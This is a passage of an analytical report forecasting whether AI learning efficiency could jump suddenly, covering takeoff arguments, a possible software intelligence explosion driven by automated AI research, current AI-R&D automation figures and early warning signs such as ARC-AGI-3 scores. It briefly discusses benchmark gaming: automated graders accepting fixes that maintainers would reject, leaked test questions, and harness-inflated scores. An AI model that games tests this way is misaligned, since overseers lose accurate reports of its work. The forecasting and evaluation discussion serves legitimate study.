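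Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could become dangerous very suddenly, discusses that forecast in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepts that an advance will always have some precursor, but denies that the precursor's effect must be proportionate to how close it comes to the advance. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain structures as people, but they don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Before the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium almost sustained a chain reaction but produced hardly any power.

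Christiano's argument works best when partial success is valuable, as it usually is for sample efficiency. Developers spend billions of dollars on expert examples, so a method that needs a tenth as many would pay for itself even if it still needed far more than a person does. Competing companies would have good reason to use it immediately and look for the next improvement. The Atari record also shows useful partial advances.

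Yudkowsky's examples fit a method that doesn't work at all until its last part is in place. Continual learning might be such a method, since an employer could not rely for long on an AI that gradually forgot its old skills as it learned new ones. But partial versions have appeared. Cursor updates its coding model from users' sessions every few hours, and robots can learn a short task from one demonstration. So Patel seems reasonable in expecting continual learning to improve gradually, as in-context learning did.

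The comparison with in-context learning is less reassuring if the learning algorithm is completely new. In-context learning improved gradually because developers kept enlarging and refining the same kind of model, which Byrnes expects researchers to replace. If they did, they could infer little from years of progress with the old kind about how fast the new kind would improve.

### How steady progress can look sudden

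Even if a learning method improves steadily, its results may improve unevenly when the test is pass-or-fail. Suppose a task has 100 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes on different steps are independent. If a model makes a mistake on each step with probability e, it completes the task with probability (1 − e)^100. The table shows how this probability changes if e halves every year.

| Year | Mistakes per step | Tasks completed |
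|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 4% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 2% | 13% |
| 4 | 1% | 37% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 78% |

Measuring only completed tasks would show almost nothing for two years and then a rapid rise, even though mistakes per step improved steadily every year. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, which makes the rise less steep.

The apparent jump comes from the choice of test, but it can still matter in practice. If a customer pays only for finished work, the completion rate matters more than the error rate, so steady progress could produce the leap in value Patel first predicted.

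The other cause is a threshold of usefulness. Early aeroplanes gradually improved in speed and range, but they had no effect on the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919, when one first had the range to fly across without stopping. It travelled about four times as fast as the best passenger ship. AI Impacts notes that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about the speed of a fast ocean liner. If it had also had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. The jump in 1919 was larger because it included 16 years of progress in flight.

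Learning on the job could have a similar threshold. Suppose a company will correct a new AI worker 20 times before giving up on it. If a model needs 10,000 corrections to learn each habit, reducing that to 1,000 or even 100 wouldn't make it any more useful to the company, but reducing it to 10 would. If companies varied widely in how many corrections they were willing to give, each improvement would win some new customers and the overall change would be smoother. Companies that could supply thousands of corrections automatically would start using the models much earlier.

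Both effects can make steady progress look like a jump, but neither adds capability beyond the steady trend. People miss the improvement before the threshold only if they watch the wrong measure. For example, anyone who followed the range of aeroplanes could have predicted roughly when one would cross the Atlantic.

### How quickly reinforcement learning spread

The clearest recent test of a fast change is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length in this way, in September 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed nearly as well as o1, and described how it had trained the model. By the end of February, Google, Anthropic and xAI had also released reasoning models.

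The method therefore reached the main competitors in about half a year. In August 2025, Millidge called it the main algorithmic improvement of recent years. Companies adopted it so quickly because they could apply it to models they had already pretrained. A new pretraining method would take longer to spread, since each developer would have to start a new training run, which might last months.

Adoption was fast, but the full gain came gradually. After the first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold saving, developers spent 2025 building more practice tasks and using more computation for reinforcement learning, and performance kept rising as they did. Outside observers saw a noticeable acceleration in mathematics and programming, spread over more than a year.

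Reinforcement learning was also much older than the breakthrough. It began to work well partly because, as Millidge notes, pretrained models had become good enough to solve some problems on their own. Epoch AI suggests that the same training would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. A method can therefore be available for years before it becomes useful, and then become useful to every leading developer at nearly the same time.

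A sample-efficient method could spread in the same way. If it worked on finished models, several companies might adopt it within months, and customers would see many products improve at about the same time. However quickly it spread, the size of the change would depend on how much the first version could do.

### When a single large step is likely

A large jump in general capability would be much more likely if most of these conditions held:

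- **Partial versions are nearly useless.** Otherwise, developers will release and improve them, and the gain will arrive in stages.
- **The advantage grows with scale.** Researchers could then overlook the method in small experiments and get a large multiplier the first time someone used it in a full training run.
- **Developers can use it immediately.** It has to run on existing chips at a bearable cost in computation, and preferably work with existing models and stored data.
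- **Few people have been looking for it, or the finders keep it secret.** Heavy competition usually turns one large advance into several smaller ones, but a company that perfected a method before releasing it could still surprise everyone else.

The last condition has become less likely to hold since investors began putting billions of dollars into sample efficiency, although a private laboratory could still keep its early results secret. Most known ways of saving data would struggle to meet the third because they use much more computation. Byrnes's brain-like algorithm would meet nearly all four if it exists and works as he imagines. An improved version of today's language models would probably fail the first, since a model that needs a tenth as many examples is worth selling long before it learns as efficiently as a person.

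## Whether automated AI research would find the advance

Even without one large idea, AI could improve abruptly if AI systems did the research much faster than people. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel describes this as the leading companies' plan. They can already train models for tasks that many workplaces share, because the cost of one very wasteful round of training is spread over billions of sessions. This approach doesn't suit jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day, so for those the companies intend to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Patel leaves open whether AI that learns slowly could do that research.

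### How small steps could add up to a jump

Dorner found that sample efficiency on Atari games doubled every 10 to 18 months. A hundredfold improvement takes six or seven doublings, or roughly five and a half to ten years at that rate. If automated researchers went through the same steps ten times as fast, they would need seven months to a year. AI Impacts wouldn't call this a discontinuity, because no single advance causes it. But if a company waited four months between releases, its next model would contain more than three years of progress at the old rate, and customers would see a jump.

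In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that AI mostly advances through methodical work. Researchers scale up something that already works, see what breaks and fix it. If he is right, automated researchers could speed up most of the field without having any radical ideas.

Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who together do twice as much work in a given time. If each doubling takes w times as much work as the one before, it takes w/2 times as long.

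| Work for each doubling, compared with the one before (w) | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Ten doublings, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.75 times | 1.9 years |
| 2 times | the same | 5 years |
| 3 times | 1.5 times | 57 years |

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from past progress that this feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. This means that w in the table could be below 2.

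### Davidson's case that they would succeed

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, also wrote its September 2026 report on data bottlenecks. He gives three reasons to expect that automated researchers would find a learning method at least as efficient as a person's.

1. **People prove that it is possible.** Some algorithm learns from as little data as people do, because brains run one.
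2. **There are many places to look.** Automated researchers could improve training from scratch, in-context learning or the use of artificial data. If all of these failed, they could search for an entirely new approach, with many copies trying different ideas at once.
3. **Learning algorithms transfer between domains, even though trained networks don't.** A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control.

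Davidson is least sure about training from scratch, because it is unclear how much its sample efficiency has improved over time. He has more hope for in-context learning, but thinks it would need "neuralese", in which a model keeps its notes as internal numerical states instead of words so it can form new concepts while it works.

The third reason matters most to the forecast because, if it holds, a company could develop the method using only digital work and then use it to learn law or nursing. Davidson adds that evolution produced a general learner without aiming for one, whereas a company could measure how well its method transfers and deliberately improve it.

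His examples support only part of this. AlphaZero learns from millions of games played under known rules, so it can't learn a job whose rules nobody can write down. The Transformer works on many kinds of data but needs a lot of each. Both are general, but neither shows that sample efficiency carries over from one domain to another. Some data-saving methods don't carry over easily. Replay and value functions, for example, help in video games but work poorly for language models. The human brain is a better example, since it learns many subjects and needs little data for each.

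### The paradigm tax

Davidson sees a problem with relying on researchers that learn slowly, which he calls the paradigm tax.

1. A company reaches "AI-human parity". It would now make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers, if those people had no AI developed after 2020.
2. The AI researchers have reached this level unevenly. They are faster and more numerous than people and have read far more, but they still need much more data to learn anything new.
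3. They know today's methods well because people have written so much about them. A model learns about the Transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and programs, not from the original paper.
4. The AI researchers then invent new methods, for which no such material exists. Adding their own few papers to the training data helps little, because they can't learn much from a few papers.
5. They therefore understand their inventions less well than the methods they started with, and may fall back below human level at research.

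The company can help its AI use new methods by having AI write a large and varied set of examples for each one, or by improving the way its models learn. It can also stay with familiar methods, but then it gives up the gains from the new ones. Davidson expects AI's difficulty with new methods to disappear once AI learns about as efficiently as people. After that, AI should be better than people at adopting new methods, because thousands of copies of a model could practise a new technique at once and gain more experience of it than any person could in the same time.

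He also expects better training data to become harder to make. Today companies get it from human experts and from software that people have built. To go beyond the best human work, AI would have to make better examples itself, for instance by spending a long time on each one. Human experts are already scarce. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice tasks for AI developers, says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that building such tasks too quickly produces "slop".

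Davidson would be surprised if all these data problems more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion. This is his judgment, not a calculated result.

### Delay without prevention

Davidson claims that such handicaps would delay the explosion but not stop progress from accelerating. In his example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With a handicap, each stage takes 50% longer (six months and one and a half months), but the second still takes a quarter as long as the first.

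The arithmetic works only if the handicap is about the same at every stage. Davidson thinks it would be, because no new method comes with a body of human writing about it. But the first inventions would probably resemble today's methods, so existing writing would still be a good guide to them. That writing would be much less useful after several rounds of invention, and the handicap could therefore grow until AI became a better learner.

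In Davidson's example, a growing handicap would hardly matter. If it made the first stage 1.5 times as long, it would have to make the second six times as long before the two stages took equal time. But suppose the stages would otherwise have taken four months and three months, which is the rate of acceleration in the first row of the table. A handicap that grew from 1.5 to 2 would then make both stages last six months, and progress would no longer accelerate. Davidson's claim is therefore safe only if the acceleration is strong to begin with.

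A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised the more basic objection that researchers need good judgment about which ideas are worth trying, and in a fast-moving field they have to keep acquiring it from few examples. The reader therefore saw a good chance that a software intelligence explosion is difficult or impossible before AI reaches roughly human sample efficiency. Davidson's report partly answers this. He expects people to keep doing the parts of research with little data at first, and thinks AI working alone could get by with constant checking and very long reasoning, although this would slow it down.

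If the reader is right, the companies' plan has its steps in the wrong order. People would have to find most of the advance, with AI doing much of the routine work, and research would accelerate sharply only afterwards.

### Telling a good learner from a good test-taker

Even if automated researchers invented many promising algorithms, they would have to choose between them. Reed doubts that they could do this inside a data centre, without a varied set of real problems. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. As evidence, he points to SWE-bench, a test in which AI fixes faults in real software. The software's maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept. He argues that if tests of programming are this misleading, a test of whether AI could win a presidential election would be worth very little.

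A large parallel search makes it more likely that a lucky score will look like a real advance. Suppose automated researchers test 1,000 equally good algorithms whose scores vary by luck, with a standard deviation of two points. The best score will be about 6.5 points above the average.

Davidson proposes developing a method on some digital tasks, such as programming and mathematics, and then testing it on very different ones. He suggests the online game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and old government computer systems, along with a few real-world tasks. An algorithm that scored well by luck on the first tasks would fall back to the average on the new ones. The researchers would need new tests in each round, because if they kept adjusting an algorithm until it passed the same tests, they would be optimising for those tests too.

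Sample efficiency is also easier to test than most abilities. A company can take a skill for which it has plenty of data, train one model on 1% of that data with the new method, and compare it with a model trained on all of the data with the old method. The test needs no new data, and the company already knows what good performance looks like.

Such tests are weakest at detecting when an algorithm relies on something that digital tasks have in common. Most digital tasks quickly give a result that a computer can check, so an algorithm that depended on fast, clear feedback could pass hundreds of them and still fail at a job where results take months. Reed's objection is therefore strong against the scenario he is attacking, a data centre cut off from the economy, but weaker against real AI companies, which could try a new method on some of their customers' work.

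### Computation for experiments

Researchers also need computation to test their ideas, and adding AI researchers doesn't provide any. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to the whole scenario. A simple model treats the two inputs as equally important:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computation for experiments)

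With computation fixed, ten times as much labour makes progress about 3.2 times as fast. Making progress ten times as fast, as in the Atari example, would take a hundred times as much labour. Doubling the number of AI researchers now speeds up the work only 1.4-fold, so acceleration requires w to be below 1.4 instead of 2.

Some advances also work better in larger training runs. Davidson supposes that algorithms might improve half as fast if training runs stopped growing. Each doubling would then take as much work as two do now. A w of 1.5 would become 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, which is too high for acceleration even if experiments needed no computation. Davidson says this "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". The history of language models makes such a slowdown a serious possibility, since Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains they measured to two changes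 whose benefits grew with scale.

Automated researchers could collect promising ideas very quickly, but would have to wait to learn which ones work in a leading model. In 90 days, Colossus 2 could run about 470 million experiments of the largest size that Patel and Han used, 10¹⁹ operations, but only about nine training runs as large as Grok 4's. Each of those runs would occupy the whole data centre for nearly ten days.

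This may hinder research on sample efficiency less than other research. A method for learning from little data can show its value in a small experiment, as the Slowrun records did with 100 million tokens. But results from small experiments don't always hold at larger scale. Qin and colleagues found that rephrased text helped very small models but lost its advantage in larger ones.

Companies would also have to give the automated researchers enough computation. In *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025), Nathan Lambert doubted that they would, because computation was scarce and most of it went to fairly certain improvements for the next model. He also thought AI was suited to optimising narrow measures such as test scores, but not to coming up with the kind of idea that led people to try GPT-3. One reader replied that *AI 2027*, the forecast Lambert was criticising, assumes AI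 that is better than people at all of research, including the messy parts. Lambert's point about computation would still apply to AI that good, although a company would have much more reason to give it a large share of its computation.

### How much AI research AI does now

By late 2026, AI was doing much of the routine work of AI research under human direction. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people set OpenAI's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

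Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in mid-August, according to Fortune (2026). The company's supply of computation had also grown, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, so AI doesn't account for the whole increase. Agents needed human help at least once in more than half of their successes at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was only a small part of the agents' work.

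AI agents' abilities are also uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports figures that OpenAI published in November. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports a broader measure that Anthropic released in September.

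These figures measure activity, which can increase without speeding up progress. The best evidence on progress comes from an investigation of Anthropic in the autumn by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the findings. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. On an index that combines many tests, capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. METR thinks automation is probably most of the reason the faster pace has continued. The public version of the findings leaves out most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative.

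Cotra estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers to have this effect:

1. Capability depends on both training computation and algorithms. If better algorithms account for the doubling, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
2. Under the square-root formula, this takes four to nine times as much research labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. She settles on about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty.

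Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it gave little weight to a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and partly because METR had found such answers unreliable in its own research.

Cotra's estimate is the same as Davidson's for the point when AI reaches parity with humans. Davidson expects research labour to be about ten times as great then, with software improving three times as fast and AI overall twice as fast. Both assume that labour and computation matter about equally, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. But if they are right, Anthropic may be close to the point where Davidson expects a software intelligence explosion to begin, and the paradigm tax should soon start to show.

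Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If the pace doubles but does not keep accelerating, ten years of progress will take five, which is a large change but not a jump.

None of these measures shows whether AI is becoming more sample efficient. Anthropic's index would also rise if automation had helped the company make more training data. Clark reports that Anthropic's models sped up a small training program 2.9-fold in May 2025 and 52-fold in April 2026. A person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. This saves time, but the model being trained still needs as much data. On PostTrainBench, a test in which agents give small models their final training, the best agents scored 25% to 28% in the spring, compared with 51% for human teams. The agents could do well on this test by applying known methods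 skilfully.

The closest case in Clark's survey to AI discovering a better learning method comes from Anthropic's safety research. A researcher gave a team of AI agents a general direction, and the agents worked on their own to find ways to supervise AI whose work is hard to check. The techniques they developed beat a human-designed baseline, but the experiment was small and the techniques did not carry over to one of the company's production models.

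## Early signs and how to read them

A much more sample-efficient method will probably leave traces before it reaches most workplaces, whether people or automated researchers find it. Some would appear in research papers, and others in what AI companies buy, sell and stop talking about. In the table, "warning" means the time between the first trace an outsider could notice and the release of a model that learns whole jobs from little experience. These times are rough judgments, since nobody has seen such an advance happen.

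| Sign | At the end of 2026 | Warning | Likeliest false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data multiplier well above 10 that holds as data grow | 12.9 on 100 million tokens, nothing comparable at large scale | A year or more, if the finders publish | A gain that vanishes at scale |
| One learning method that works unchanged on text, games and robots | No example that also saves much data | Years, or less than one if Byrnes is right | Separate tuning for each domain |
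| Few actions or demonstrations needed on unfamiliar tasks | True of small puzzles and short robot tasks | Months | Helpful software around the model, or practice on similar tasks |
| Spending on expert data falls while capability rises | Spending was still growing in mid-2026 | Months | Models that write their own training data |
| Laboratories compete to learn from customers' work | A few products do this, but many firms resist | Months | Ordinary demand for more data |
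| Leading laboratories stop publishing on the subject | Hard to judge, because they already publish little | A year or more | Ordinary commercial secrecy |
| Followers fall further behind the leaders | About 3 to 10 months behind, with no clear trend | None, since the gap widens after the advance | Followers losing access to chips or to the leaders' outputs |

### Data multipliers that hold as data grow

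The Slowrun record of 12.9 doesn't show whether the same methods would help a leading developer. In the Chinchilla law, the loss from having too little data is B/D^β. A method that only lowers B gives a one-time gain, with the same multiplier at every scale. A method that raises the exponent from β to β′ becomes more valuable as data grow:

data multiplier ∝ D^(β′/β − 1)

Here D is the amount of data the new method uses. Suppose three methods all have a multiplier of 10 on 100 million tokens.

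| New exponent, compared with the old | 100 million tokens | 1.6 billion | 40 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% lower | 10 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| The same | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20% higher | 10 | 17 | 130 |

A steeper exponent would therefore matter much more than another Slowrun record. Looking for one would also take fairly little compute, because the best and worst of these methods already differ threefold at 1.6 billion tokens, the most that Kim and colleagues tried. Their own recipes behaved roughly like the middle row. If somebody published a result like the bottom row, developers would still have to confirm it at larger scales and then train a full-size model, so this sign could come a year or more before any jump in capability.

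Another small-scale test is ARC-AGI-1, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles, each with its own hidden rule. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small model trained from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, in an hour and a half on one gaming chip. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. By December 2026, another model trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, had scored 35.7% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Such scores are evidence of sample efficiency only if the model learned from the original puzzles, because developers can also generate a huge number of artificial ones to train on.

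The amount of text that developers use is a cruder check. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that, among models whose parameters anyone can download, the ratio of training data to active parameters (those used for each token) had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. A large fall in that ratio would be a sign of more sample-efficient learning. A continued rise would be weaker evidence against it, because developers also use extra text to keep models small and cheap to run.

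### One method for several domains

A more general sign would be a single algorithm that, with the same settings, learned to use a language, play a video game and control a robot arm from about as much experience as a person needs. No published method does this. Transformers can handle all three kinds of data, but they need a lot of each.

Results are most likely to mislead when researchers tune the method separately for each domain. A fair test would fix the settings before running the algorithm on the second domain. It would also start from an untrained network or include the pretraining data in the sample count, since a model trained on web text has already learned a lot about games and robots.

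A method that worked on small problems in three domains would be the best evidence for Byrnes's brain-like algorithm. It might also be the most urgent sign, because if he is right about how much work would remain, a team of 30 could finish it in a year or less. If he is wrong, the method might need many years of improvement before it could do a job.

### Unfamiliar puzzles and short demonstrations

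The most striking change in 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules and goals the player must work out. Chollet (2026) reports that people can finish all of the games, which require no language and very little outside knowledge. A score of 100% means finishing every level with no more actions than a typical person took on a first attempt, so the test comes close to measuring sample efficiency directly. ARC Prize, which runs the test, set the human standard by recording about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who finished each level.

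ARC Prize's standard set-up gives every model the same simple interface and lets it keep notes. The leading models scored below 1% in March. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, got 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* show 7.8% for GPT-5.6 and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 2 September. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% by early December.

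Most people heard a different number, the 99.9% that Astra scored with OpenAI's own harness. A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools it can use, what information it keeps between moves and how it handles a long session. OpenAI's harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that many reports compared this 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 had scored in the standard set-up. With OpenAI's harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting at "none".

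A better harness can also greatly improve an old model's performance. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues published *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, in which existing models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95%, with no change to its parameters. The comparison slightly overstates the harness's effect, because the team reran games that had gone badly, using more reasoning, and kept the better score. But the result shows that much of the ability was already there two months before Astra.

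The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet as accepting general settings that are open to every customer, but not software built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. That rule is reasonable for a competition, but the standard set-up is safer for judging whether a learning method has improved, because it holds the software constant.

By that measure, Astra was a better learner than GPT-5.6, which had come out eight weeks earlier. In OpenAI's harness, it took an average of 52% fewer actions per level than the human standard and beat that standard on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it could solve the games. Instead, models usually either misunderstood a game or, once they understood it, played about as efficiently as a person. This helps explain why the scores rose so abruptly.

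The improvement was much smaller elsewhere. Epoch AI combines many tests into a general index of capability and finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166, which was 4 points above GPT-5.6 and only 2 above the previous leader, Claude Fable 5.1. At the usual rate, a 2-point gain takes less than two months. A sudden general jump equal to two years of progress would add 28 points and be hard to miss. A jump equal to a few months of progress could go unnoticed because the scores are imprecise. GPT-5.5's score of 158, for example, had an uncertainty range from 155 to 166.

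ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out much of what a job requires. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and a model keeps what it learns from a game in its notes, not in its parameters. A stronger sign would be a model that updated its parameters as it played, needed fewer actions in each new game than in the last, and could still play the first game after finishing the final one.

The scores rose from near zero to 62.7% in about five months, but people who looked beyond them could see earlier hints that models had part of the ability. ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored close to zero, and found that the models were often right about the effect of a single action but wrong about how the game as a whole worked.

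In robotics, Generalist AI still has the best results, on tasks that last seconds. A much stronger sign would be a robot that could be shown an hour's work and repeat it the next day, or one that learned its hundredth skill without losing the first. Robot companies need customers and investors, so they will probably show such results soon after getting them. But they choose which tasks to show, and a task that looks new may resemble thousands in the robot's training data.

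### What companies buy, sell and publish

In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel expected that suppliers of expert data would soon earn tens of billions of dollars a year. If a large developer suddenly cut its orders for this data while its models kept improving at professional work, a better learning method would be one explanation.

Another explanation is that models had begun to write the examples and build the practice tasks themselves. This would also cut spending on experts, but the trained model might need as many examples as before.

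Spending might not fall even after a breakthrough. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion teaching its models 100 skills, at $10 million each. If a new method cuts the cost to $1 million per skill, the developer can teach the same 100 skills for $100 million or spend the same $1 billion on 1,000 skills. Many companies would choose to teach more skills, given how valuable rare ones could be. The number of experts per skill is therefore a better measure than total spending. Suppliers such as Mercor and Surge publish job listings that could show a change in this number. A shift from hundreds of experts in each speciality to a handful in each of a thousand specialities would be hard to explain with present methods, unless those few experts were only checking what a model had written.

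Another visible sign would be developers offering customers subsidies in exchange for their data. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel expects such subsidies above all for difficult and economically important work, and compares them to Google giving away search. Firms' reluctance to share data suggests that competition for it has barely started outside products such as Cursor's.

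Contract terms and prices are public or soon leak, so outsiders could notice the change within weeks. But developers already want customers' data with present methods, so the sign of a more sample-efficient method would be interest in small amounts of it. Cursor needs billions of tokens per update, which only a popular product can supply. A developer with a more efficient method might pay just as eagerly for data from a few months of work at one specialised firm.

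Silence is harder to interpret, because competition gives leading laboratories enough reason to keep quiet whether or not they have found anything. A laboratory going quiet on a subject it used to publish on would be more informative than a long-standing silence. If the Google researchers who developed Nested Learning stayed at the company but stopped publishing on how models learn after release, and nobody announced that the project had failed, outsiders would have some reason to suspect progress. The publications might stop a year or more before a product appeared, but they would also stop if the company had only become more careful with its secrets.

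### The gap between leaders and followers

Patel infers from the small gap between the leading developers and their followers that data must be the main driver of progress. A follower can send questions to a leader's model through its public interface and train on the answers, but it can't copy the leader's training settings, tricks or small design changes this way. If those drove most of the progress, Patel argues, catching up would be harder than it is.

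A leader with a much better learning method should pull ahead, because followers could copy what its model knew but not the method it used to learn.

A small gap is weaker evidence for data than a widening gap is for a secret method, because algorithms also spread through papers, people who change jobs and rediscovery. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was only 130 days behind on its release. If ideas, data or both spread within a few months, the gap would be small.

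Most estimates compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, which developers offer only as a service. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 tests, have each measured the gap.

| Source | What it measured | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 |
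| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on a range of tests | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability index | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Tests with private questions | 8–10 |
| AISI | Cyber tasks, with a model from June 2026 | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6–7 |
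| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, on another index | 3 |

These figures don't show a leader pulling away. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap has grown since January 2025, but AISI finds that the gap on cyber tasks has shrunk from the 6 to 10 months it measured for models from early and mid-2025. The latest estimate of the gap in general capability is the same as in October 2025.

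Small changes in these numbers mean little. Raschka put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though only the date had changed. How large the gap looks also depends on the unit. In May, Epoch AI described it as four months or 8 points on its index, but at the long-run rate of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months.

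On the new tasks in ARC-AGI-3, an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% in October, while the leading closed models were above 96%. A gap that large seems to be what we should expect from an algorithmic lead if Patel's argument is right. But the high scores came from models in their developers' own harnesses, and DeepSeek's model belongs to a smaller, faster line. In the standard set-up, the best closed model had scored only 7.8% in early July, so DeepSeek was a little over three months behind a level that the leaders had passed very quickly.

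If open-weight models follow the leaders by three to eight months, one of them should reach Astra's standard score of 62.7% between December 2026 and May 2027. If none has by the end of 2027, some part of the leaders' method is probably hard to copy. Faisal reports that the winner of ARC Prize's own ARC-AGI-3 competition has already scored 72.6% with an open-source system that runs offline, but entrants build their systems for the contest, so this is weak evidence about general models.

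The leading companies have stayed close to one another. Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-3 with its own harness 41 days after Astra, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 97.7% after 68 days. That is little time to copy a rival and train a new model, so both companies were probably already working on similar methods.

### How to check for a false alarm

Better data is the most common cause of a false alarm, because you can't tell from a finished model whether it learned more from each example or had better examples. Only a developer can settle the question properly, by training models with the old and new methods on the same data. Outsiders can test a model on something that didn't exist when it was trained, such as a newly invented game, but the developer may have trained it on thousands of similar games.

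Distillation can make a student model look very efficient because a stronger model has already done the resource-intensive learning. The student's weakness tends to show on the hardest tasks, where it has no good answers to copy or has learned the answers without the ability behind them. AISI and CAISI tested how well the Chinese model Kimi K3 could write attacks against software. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it led the open-weight models but couldn't manage the most difficult levels. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation, but too little computation or training on such tasks could produce the same pattern.

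Leaked test questions raise scores without any improvement in learning, which may explain why the LessWrong analysis found a smaller gap on public tests than on private ones. The analysis suggests that developers of open models either trained on public questions by accident or practised for the tests. Private tests are safer but not perfectly private, because ARC Prize has to send the questions to a company's computers to test its closed model.

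The main risk in relying on academic results is that the gains may vanish at scale. Training on rephrased text and training on artificial patterns both helped small models, but stopped helping when the models were larger or had more text. A single result on a small model therefore doesn't show that a method will work at scale, however large the gain. Testing at three or four scales, with the baseline tuned equally well at each, would expose most of these failures.

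### Who would see the advance first

The developer's researchers would know first, when a small experiment worked. If the method required a new model, a large training run might take another three months. The company could then use the model internally before releasing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos for four months. On that schedule, at least seven months would pass between the decision to train and the public release. A method that worked on finished models would shorten the training time but not necessarily the period of internal use.

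During those months, suppliers of expert data might notice a change in orders, and customers might notice the developer asking for records of their work, but neither group would know why. Outside evaluators could learn more if the developer gave them access, as Anthropic did with METR, but they might not be free to publish what they found.

Public tests and estimates of the gap between laboratories would not show a breakthrough until a model that uses it is released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models. If a follower is three months behind the best public model, and the leader has been using a better private one for four months, the real gap may be closer to seven months. The leader could also use those four months to improve its next model.

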